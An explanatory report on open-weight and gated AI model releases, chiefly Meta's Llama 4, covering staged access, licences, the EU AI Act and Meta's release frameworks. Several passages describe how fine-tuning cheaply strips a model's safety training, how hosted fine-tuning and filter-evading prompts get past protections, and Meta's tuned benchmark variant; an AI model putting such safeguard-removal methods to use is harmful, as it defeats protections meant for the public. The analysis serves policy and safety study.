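# Open-weight AI model releases and staged or gated access: Llama 4 and its rivals

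## What it means to release a model's weights

A trained large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs them. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. A developer therefore has to decide who gets them. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others make the model closed by keeping the weights on their own servers and selling use of the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. In 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models as open-weight, and Anthropic released Claude 4 as closed.

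The choice of whether to release weights matters more as open-weight models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Supporters say open weights benefit research, competition and privacy. Critics answer that people whom no developer would accept as customers can use the models too, and that a model can't be recalled once it has been downloaded.

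### What a person can do with the file

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights contain nearly everything that spending produces. Copying them takes only storage and bandwidth. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline, so medical or financial records can stay on site. They can also examine the model's internal activity as it runs, compress the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data).

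Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. In another, a different team did something similar with about a hundred training examples.

The hardware needed to run a model depends mostly on how many weights it has. At two bytes each, 13 billion weights fill about 26 gigabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), quoting the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, noted that the 13-billion version could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. By November 2026, Willison had a model with 27 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, running on a laptop.

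Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other extreme. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 1.56 terabytes even in a compact number format. It needs about eight Nvidia B300 chips at minimum, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use, according to the cloud company Northflank.

The cost of hardware only partly prevents misuse of the largest open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes so much computing and skill. But they also note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, which lets everyone else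 skip the difficult step. Those users would still need a machine that can run the altered model, or a company willing to run it for them, which is a real barrier for a model of Kimi K3's size but very little of one for a model that fits on a laptop.

### Six steps of access

Few releases are simply open or closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Irene Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, treated gating as a separate choice. A developer can restrict a hosted model to approved users, and it can try to do the same with a download. Staged release also fits awkwardly as a level, since it describes movement from one level to another over time. Sorted by what the developer can still do, the steps look like this:

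| Step | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Every safeguard | Outside scrutiny |
| Selected testers, on the developer's servers | Try the model under agreed conditions | Choice of users, filters, monitoring, power to withdraw access | Certainty about who sees the results |
| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or API | Filters, monitoring, rate limits, bans, updates, shutdown | Personal knowledge of each user |
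| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on the developer's servers | The same, plus a view of the training data | Confidence that trained-in refusals survive |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and share the model anywhere | Safeguards inside the weights, while they last; licence terms | Filters, monitoring, bans, forced updates, shutdown |
| Full publication | Study and repeat the training as well | The same as for downloadable weights | Control over the training data and code |

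Hosted access is less secure than it looks in the table. Users can share passwords and find prompts that get past the filters. But the developer can detect a pattern of abuse, close the account and repair the filter.

Hosted fine-tuning weakens that position but doesn't end it. *MAIAM* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used a developer's own fine-tuning service to remove the protections trained into its closed model. A developer can inspect the examples that customers submit, but customers with bad intentions can disguise them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer planning to publish weights could offer hosted fine-tuning first, leave the training data largely unrestricted, and watch what people try to make of the model while the developer can still change its plans.

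Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but because the filter is a separate program, anyone running the model can leave it out. Publishing one still helps honest users who want protection against accidents. To guard against other users, the developer depends on whatever it trained into the model or kept out of the training data.

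A licence still formally applies after a model's weights are downloaded, but it can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence forbade it. A developer can sue a company that has an address and assets, but it can do little to enforce the licence against an anonymous user or a foreign army.

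Full publication adds less to the immediate risk of misuse than releasing the weights did, because the working model is already out. But it lets others repeat the training with changes, and Solaiman counted code and training details among the components that people could use to cause harm. If a developer had kept dangerous material out of its training data, others could follow the published method and add that material back.

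### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and tended to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same faults in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

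Platforms can delete a model from their listings, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. But a determined wrongdoer needs only one surviving copy, on a private disk or a file-sharing network.

A developer can release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public, so waiting has some value however dangerous the model turns out to be. A month's delay may reveal a problem while the developer can still withhold the weights. But the same reasoning applies every month and on its own would justify waiting forever, so developers have to weigh it against what researchers and users go without in the meantime.

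The permanence of a weight release also helps researchers repeat experiments. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them. A scientist who has saved a model's weights can still run it.

### GPT-2 and marginal risk

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to slow a release. In February 2019, it had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company published a version with 117 million parameters and withheld the large model's weights, the dataset and the training code. In May, it published a 345-million version and shared the 774-million and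 1.5-billion versions with partners in AI and security. It published the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

GPT-2 was released in stages as a series of increasingly large models. Later staged releases usually widen access to a single model, but they keep GPT-2's purpose of giving people time to study each step before the next. OpenAI recorded that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar model called GROVER, also held back its large versions at first.

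When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported what it had learned over the previous nine months. Readers in a Cornell survey gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the large model's text, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the public had only had the smaller versions, which limits that finding, and the company conceded that it could not know of every threat.

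OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because many others could already train something as good. Asking how much worse a release would make things, given what already exists, has since become the standard way to frame these decisions. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, which they define as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model that explains how to write a phishing email may do harm, but it adds very little if every search engine turns up the same advice.

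In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. Later that year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor them and act. Both judgments concerned models much weaker than those of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues expected assessments of marginal risk to change as models and defences did. Developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, have since begun to measure marginal risk directly.

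Judging releases by marginal risk has a flaw that better measurement will not fix, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise some risk by 5% over the one before, and each passes review because 5% seems tolerable, the risk ends up about 63% higher, even though no one approved an increase of that size. A developer that uses marginal risk to decide on a release also needs an absolute limit. Without one, it is mostly promising not to be much worse than its competitors.

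### The LLaMA leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the company's first LLaMA models on 24 February, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta let researchers download the weights only after approving their applications case by case. Within days, someone had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and they spread across file-sharing networks.

In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

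In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API. The API question was the important one. Solaiman had written that February that gating a download is unreliable, because researchers share files within their circles without the developer seeing it. Better vetting would have made each recipient less likely to leak the model, but it takes only one to release the file. With an API the researchers would have had no file to share, but they also couldn't have looked inside the model, which was much of the reason for giving it to them.

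### Two jobs for a partner platform

Developers usually rely on cloud companies, model hubs and hosting services to distribute a model. Hugging Face stores the files for anyone to download, while services such as Amazon Bedrock run the model for customers without suitable hardware. These intermediaries can also control access by checking who customers are, monitoring what they do, and refusing some of them.

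With a closed model, a partner that hosts the model can also control who uses it, because customers can get access only through the partner or the developer. If both refuse a customer, that customer can't use the model. Once the weights are public, a customer refused by one host can go to another or download the file. Tse and colleagues nonetheless call distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining points of control. That seems right for very large models, because so few people can run one at home.

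A dedicated model host knows which model each customer is using, and a developer can arrange monitoring with it, but a general cloud provider that rents out bare machines may not know which models its customers run. On hubs, the difficulty is that users upload many altered copies, which do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

### Open weights and open source

News reports and company announcements often call downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, asks for a good deal more. Under version 1.0 of its definition for AI, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

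- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The third requirement lets a developer withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, provided that it describes all the data, says where the data came from and how it was processed, and lists whatever others can obtain. The same conditions apply to the phrase "open source weights", so a developer cannot meet the definition by claiming only that the weights are open source.

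Most well-known downloadable models fail this test. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source programme offices, lists Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as non-compliant, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open-source AI. Llama fails because Meta publishes neither the training data nor the training code, and because its licences, including Llama 4's, restrict what users may do.

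The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since a person needs only the weights to strip a model's safeguards, but it matters a good deal for research. Much of the work on how models function internally requires only the weights, but researchers need the training data to trace a model's bias back to its source. Without that data, outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model was trained on the questions in the benchmark its developer is advertising.

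## Llama 4: what Meta released, withheld and restricted

Meta launched Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, for download and previewed a much larger third model, Behemoth, without releasing it. The launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), repeated Meta's view that openness helps innovation and benefits both developers and Meta. The download terms limited that openness by excluding developers based in the European Union and requiring the world's largest technology companies to ask for permission.

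### Scout and Maverick

Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. In Maverick's expert layers, every token passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others. Both models therefore use only 17 billion weights per token, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick.

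A machine running one of these models calculates with only the active weights but has to keep all the weights in memory. Scout's weights take up about 55 gigabytes at half a byte each, so they fit on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Maverick's take up about 400 gigabytes at one byte each, and Meta designed Maverick to run on a single server of H100s. A small company or a university department could afford to rent either machine.

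Meta released the Llama 4 models both as pretrained base models, which continue a text, and as instruction-tuned versions, which answer requests. Meta's model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data and then adding safety training during fine-tuning, which the base models don't undergo. Someone who wants a Llama 4 model without refusals can therefore train a base model to follow instructions instead of removing refusals from a tuned version. This takes more work, but the only safeguard they encounter is the filtered data.

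Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The training data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades developers on what they disclose, found in its *Meta Transparency Report* that Meta had not named the public datasets it used.

### What became of Behemoth

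Behemoth had 288 billion active weights and nearly two trillion in total. Meta claimed that the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several maths and science tests. Meta said it was holding Behemoth back because it was still training, and gave no release date.

The reasons for withholding Behemoth soon changed. In May, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the launch from June to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. According to a New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, Meta had finished training Behemoth by July but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. The report added that teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced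 a new Superintelligence Lab, and that senior members of the lab discussed abandoning it for a closed model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed (*Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana).

Behemoth was still unreleased in April 2026, according to the software company Codersera, and Meta had given no public timetable. In August 2026 Meta's download page, *Llama 4*, offered only Scout and Maverick. The press accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they all attribute the delay to the model's performance, and none mentions a safety concern.

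Some of what Behemoth had learned reached the public through Maverick, because Meta used Behemoth as Maverick's teacher, a technique called distillation. Meta trained Maverick both to predict the next token in a text and to match the probabilities that Behemoth gave to the possible next tokens, and varied the balance between the two goals during training. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* (2025) lists the remaining details of the distillation as undisclosed. If a developer ever withholds a teacher model for being dangerous, it will need to check how much of the danger its published students have picked up.

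### The form and the 700 million users

To download the weights from Hugging Face, people had to accept the licence and give Meta their full legal name, date of birth and organisation's name with all its corporate identifiers. This was less restrictive than the case-by-case approval Meta used for the first LLaMA models in 2023. Stanford CRFM judged that these requirements did "not seem to substantially restrict access to the weights", and scored the models as openly released.

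The licence also makes the form easy to avoid, because it lets anyone who holds the weights pass on copies if they include the agreement. The form gives Meta a record of who accepted its terms directly, which could help in a contract dispute, but it would barely delay someone willing to give a false name.

A separate clause requires a company to request a licence from Meta if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in March 2025, the calendar month before Llama 4's release. Meta can refuse the request at its sole discretion. A company that first passes 700 million users after that month keeps its rights.

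Meta had used the same threshold for Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. The wording fits that description, but the clause works more as a demand to negotiate than as a ban. Google and Microsoft both have far more than 700 million users, and Meta thanked both companies' cloud businesses as Llama 4 partners, so they presumably reached terms.

### The exclusion of European developers

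Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the licence, contains the European restriction. Meta grants no rights over its multimodal Llama 4 models, which accept images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so the restriction covered every Llama 4 model Meta had released. In 2024, European developers had been able to use Llama 3.1, which handled only text.

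The policy makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the policy applies in practice. An engineer who lives in the EU and works for an American company may use Scout at work but not for personal projects. The American company may build a product on Scout in its European office and sell it to Europeans, but a company based in the EU may not build the same product.

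The restriction makes more sense as a way for Meta to limit its legal exposure than as a safeguard, because the models and the people using them are the same in each case. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* quotes Meta's reason for withholding earlier multimodal models, "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". European regulators had questioned whether Meta could lawfully train on Facebook and Instagram posts. But ITPro noted that Meta planned to release the models in the UK, which has similar data protection law, so privacy rules alone don't explain the decision. For Llama 4, the Dutch outlet IO+ pointed to the EU's AI Act instead, though this was its own inference, not a reason Meta had given.

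A platform can enforce such a rule more firmly than a licence can. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, the software developer Nils Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that a notice on Hugging Face said Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Such a block stops only downloads from that page, so a European developer could still get an unlicensed copy from somebody else.

### Partners and the Llama API

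On launch day, Meta offered the weights on its own site and on Hugging Face, and promised availability through other partners "in the coming days". It thanked 38 companies, from chip makers to consultancies. GitHub (2025) added both models to GitHub Models on 14 April, nine days after the launch. Meta's hosting partners mostly widened access to models that the public could already download, whereas OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 got the larger versions early.

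The partners passed Meta's terms on to their customers and sometimes added their own. Microsoft's Azure catalogue entry, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, repeats the European exclusion. NVIDIA put its trial service under its own terms of service and model licence, and also listed Meta's licence. A host's own terms bind customers who use its copy, but customers who dislike them can choose another host or run the model themselves.

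Meta also opened its own hosted service, the Llama API, in a limited preview announced at its LlamaCon event on 29 April. OSAI Index (2025), which rates how open AI models are, recorded that September that the API had a waitlist and was not available in the EU. The service let developers use Llama without their own hardware or a third-party host. As the host, Meta could also control how the models were used, and it built its Llama Guard 4 filter into a moderation service for the API. Meta confirms that it has no access to what people type or what the model produces when they use downloaded weights.

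This control did little against misuse, since anyone Meta kept on the waitlist could download the same models. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) that the API's terms included both the 700-million-user limit and the European ban on multimodal models until July 2026, when Meta renamed the service Meta Model API and dropped both restrictions. This suggests that Meta had some other motive for the restrictions than being unable to supervise downloaded models, since it wouldn't have needed them on its own servers if that were the reason.

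### Which restrictions were about safety

Meta defends its licence as a whole on safety grounds. Its FAQ describes a balance between open access and protections against misuse. Taken one at a time, most of the restrictions had other purposes:

| Restriction | Whom it affected | Reason Meta gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth kept back | Everyone | Still training | Technical, and later weak performance, according to press reports |
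| Download form | People downloading from Meta's pages | None on the form | Legal, as a record of acceptance |
| Permission above 700 million users | A few very large companies | None in the licence | Commercial |
| No rights over multimodal models | Developers based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation, given for earlier models | Legal |
| Llama API waitlist | Would-be API customers | Limited preview | Commercial |
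| List of banned uses | All users | Safe and fair use | Safety, with some legal protection for Meta |

Meta's use policy is the only one of its restrictions with a clear safety purpose. It bans using the models to make malware or weapons, do military work, or run critical infrastructure, and it bans removing their safety measures. One banned use described in Meta's FAQ is an electricity company using Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's grid. Meta has no direct way to police the policy after a download, so it relies largely on reports of violations, which people can submit by email or through several web forms.

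### The safety tests and Meta's own rule

Two months before the launch, Meta (2025) had published its Frontier AI Framework, which sets out when it will release a model. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta wrote threat scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help, and it sorts models by how far they would help someone carry one out:

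- Critical: the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development.
- High: the model would give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta does not release the model.
- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

Under this rule, publishing Llama 4 implies a rating of moderate, but neither the announcement nor the model card gives a rating or mentions the framework. The framework may not have applied to Llama 4. Its opening section covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while its glossary covers only those that exceed them. Meta compared Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were not the strongest models of the time, and compared only Behemoth with GPT-4.5.

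In the model card, Meta describes its assessments of three severe risks but states a conclusion only for cyberattacks. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran tests designed by experts to see whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help an attacker. For child safety, a team of experts assessed what the model could produce. For cyberattacks, Meta set Llama 4 and comparable models challenges in automating attacks and exploiting software flaws, and found no risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It did not publish scores for these challenges or name the challenges or the other models.

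Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for its risk evaluations because Meta had disclosed no results. It also noted that Meta had not named any outside organisation that tested the models before release. Meta did not publish how Llama 4 performed on the weapons tests, but it did report in the announcement that the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

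The setup of some of Meta's tests also limits what they can show about open weights. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama with Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that anyone running the weights can leave out. In the framework, Meta had promised to test models equipped with the tools an attacker might add. The model card does not mention whether Meta did this for Llama 4, or whether it tried fine-tuning the models to behave harmfully.

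Meta's decision may still have been right. Meta reported that Maverick only roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding, and V3's weights were already public, so releasing Maverick probably added little risk. But this is an inference from general benchmarks, and Meta did not make the argument in either document.

The framework also has a shifting baseline, as is common in marginal-risk rules, because Meta measures uplift against a control group that may use "existing AI models". A dangerous ability therefore stops counting once another developer has released a model that has it. A model "uniquely" enables a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without it, so neither of two equally dangerous rival models would qualify. Meta also conceded that there was not yet a scientific way to quantify uplift definitively, which leaves the final judgement to senior managers. The Center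 for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only misuse and ignored the risks of AI agents.

Meta later revised the rule in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and the framework adds loss of control to the list of risks. Meta also promises a report with each frontier release, open or closed, containing its evaluation results and its reasons for releasing the model. Such a report for Llama 4 would have filled most of the gaps in the model card.

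### The LMArena dispute

Meta advertised Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", a qualification that was easy to miss. The Decoder reported that this version was specially tuned and was not the model Meta had released, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted the company had optimised it for LMArena.

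Codersera, a secondary source, reports that the experimental version ranked second and the public Maverick about 32nd. It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, telling the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Fortune (2026) still described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud" when Meta unveiled its next flagship, the closed Muse Spark.

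Open weights helped to expose the mismatch, because LMArena could rank the model that everyone else had downloaded and Meta could not swap in a better one. A company that serves a closed model can change it without telling anyone, so a similar mismatch would be harder to prove. The public can also check some of Meta's other claims. Meta advertised that Scout could process 10 million tokens at once, although it had trained the model on stretches of 256,000, and anyone with enough computer memory can test how well Scout performs beyond that length.

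Outsiders could not examine the experimental version because Meta never published its weights. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta also did not disclose whether its training data overlapped with the benchmark questions. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's documents, separates the marketing claims from the results in the model card. The 1417 score appears only in the announcement, not in the model card.

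Researchers can also check Meta's safety claims by running their own weapons tests on Scout and Maverick, but only after the release, when Meta can no longer take the weights back. Meta lost some credibility over a misleading chatbot ranking, but a mistaken safety rating could do lasting harm before anyone outside the company had a chance to find the error.

### Training compute and the EU AI Act

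The EU AI Act uses training compute as a rough measure of danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of a model in either group must test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if the weights are public.

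Below the threshold, the Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

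Meta did not report how many operations it took to train Llama 4, but we can estimate the number from its other figures. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Multiplying six by Scout's 17 billion active weights and 40 trillion training tokens gives about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁵ threshold |
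|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 41% |
| Maverick | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 518% |

These are estimates, and Behemoth's is the least certain because Meta gave "more than 30 trillion" tokens as the size of its overall data mixture without saying how many were used to train Behemoth. Even a large error would not change the conclusion, because Behemoth would have crossed the threshold after about 5.8 trillion tokens.

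Scout's figure can be checked against the 5 million hours of H100 time Meta reported for the model. If the chips had sustained 390 trillion operations per second, the rate Meta reported for Behemoth, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is higher than the first estimate but still below the threshold.

Maverick's status is less clear because of its teacher, Behemoth. The Act's recitals count computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data. Running Maverick's 22 trillion tokens through Behemoth would take about 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion operations, or 1.3 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold without counting any of Maverick's own training. Meta said it got most of these outputs as a by-product of training Behemoth, so it could argue that the computation counts toward Behemoth alone. Whether Maverick exceeds the threshold may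 therefore depend on which model that computation is assigned to.

Llama 4 would struggle to qualify for the exemption even if it were below the threshold. Meta published the weights and described the architecture, but its licence bans some uses, makes very large companies ask for permission, and denies European developers the rights that the exemption requires.

None of these duties applied on launch day. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. This counts somewhat against IO+'s theory that the AI Act prompted the European exclusion, although Meta's lawyers could anticipate the rules. Meta had already applied the exclusion to Llama 3.2 the year before.

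## Meta after Llama 4: a closed flagship and a small open model

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken closed versions of Unix. He also argued that giving models away cost Meta little revenue, because it did not sell access to them, and that an open standard would keep it from depending on a rival's technology. On safety, he argued that if AI was widely available, large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off smaller bad actors.

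Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later, writing in a July 2025 letter on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. The Decoder concluded that Meta no longer seemed to plan to release its most advanced models. Zuckerberg also reported the first signs that Meta's systems were slowly improving themselves, which would be a reason for caution. But by then Llama 4 had disappointed and Behemoth was stalled, so Meta had other reasons to reconsider open releases.

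### Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, without releasing its weights. Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired from the data company Scale AI, developed the model. *Life After Llama* describes it as leading on some health and image benchmarks but falling short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps.

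People in the US could use Muse Spark through the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses within weeks, according to Claw Times, which drew on CNBC and The Verge. The website required a Facebook or Instagram login (Willison, 2026, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*). Developers had less access, because Meta opened the API only as a private preview for selected users. A company that ran Llama on its own machines could not move to Muse Spark without sending its data to Meta.

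Meta presented the closure as temporary, at least for the model family as a whole. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and ensure the versions added no new level of safety risk. Zuckerberg then wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

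Meta turned Muse Spark into a product for developers, releasing version 1.1 on 9 July and version 1.2 in early August, along with a coding assistant called Muse Code. The discounts given in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* imply a standard API price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The discounted prices, $0.10 and $0.20, are for customers who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers, an exchange Meta could not make with people running downloaded weights.

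### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep its legal notices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The new licence drops Llama 4's limit on a company's user numbers, its list of banned uses and its exclusion of Europeans. Users still do not get everything that went into making the model, as Jewish World Review noted, so the licence alone does not make Glimmer open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

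Glimmer acquired much of its knowledge from Meta's closed flagship, Muse Spark. Verdict describes three phases of training. In the first, Meta distilled Muse Spark into Glimmer, as it had distilled Behemoth into Maverick. In the second, it added longer texts and examples of agentic work. In the third, it combined worked examples and reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them. Outsiders would struggle to copy this process through an API, because hosted services rarely reveal a model's full probabilities.

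At two bytes per weight, Glimmer would take up about 60 gigabytes. Meta also published compressed versions and measured the speed of a 17-gigabyte configuration on two MacBook models and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Hardware therefore barely limits who can run the model or retrain a compressed copy of it.

### What the framework requires of an open release

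Meta said it had evaluated Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed it for open release in all relevant categories, according to Verdict. The framework is the April 2026 revision of the release rules Meta published before Llama 4. Meta no longer rules out developing a model it rates critical or releasing one it rates high, if it can show that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

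The change helps closed models much more than open ones. Meta can add filters and monitoring to a hosted model, and need only show that these withstand clever prompts. For open weights, under the framework, Meta must also assume an adversary who can retrain the model. Since fine-tuning can easily remove refusals, a model that Meta rates high would be very hard to release openly. An open model probably has to be rated moderate on its abilities alone.

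Meta therefore does more testing before it releases a model's weights. It starts with a version without safety mitigations, and may train that version to stop refusing requests. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also runs a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model in the dangerous field itself to estimate the most help someone misusing it could get.

For cyberattacks, the framework then gives numbers:

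1. Meta sets the model simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, its rating is moderate or lower.
2. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta will not release it in that form until it has faced realistic challenges.
3. The rating stays high if the model, for example, breaks into a defended corporate-style network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

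The first hurdle is strict because a puzzle counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded on 13% of its attempts at each puzzle would score about 75%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

The biological rules are looser. Meta compares a model with experts in the field but gives no single cut-off for dangerous ability. One illustrative standard is that a model rated above moderate should respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in a test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when the tester uses known tricks to get past refusals.

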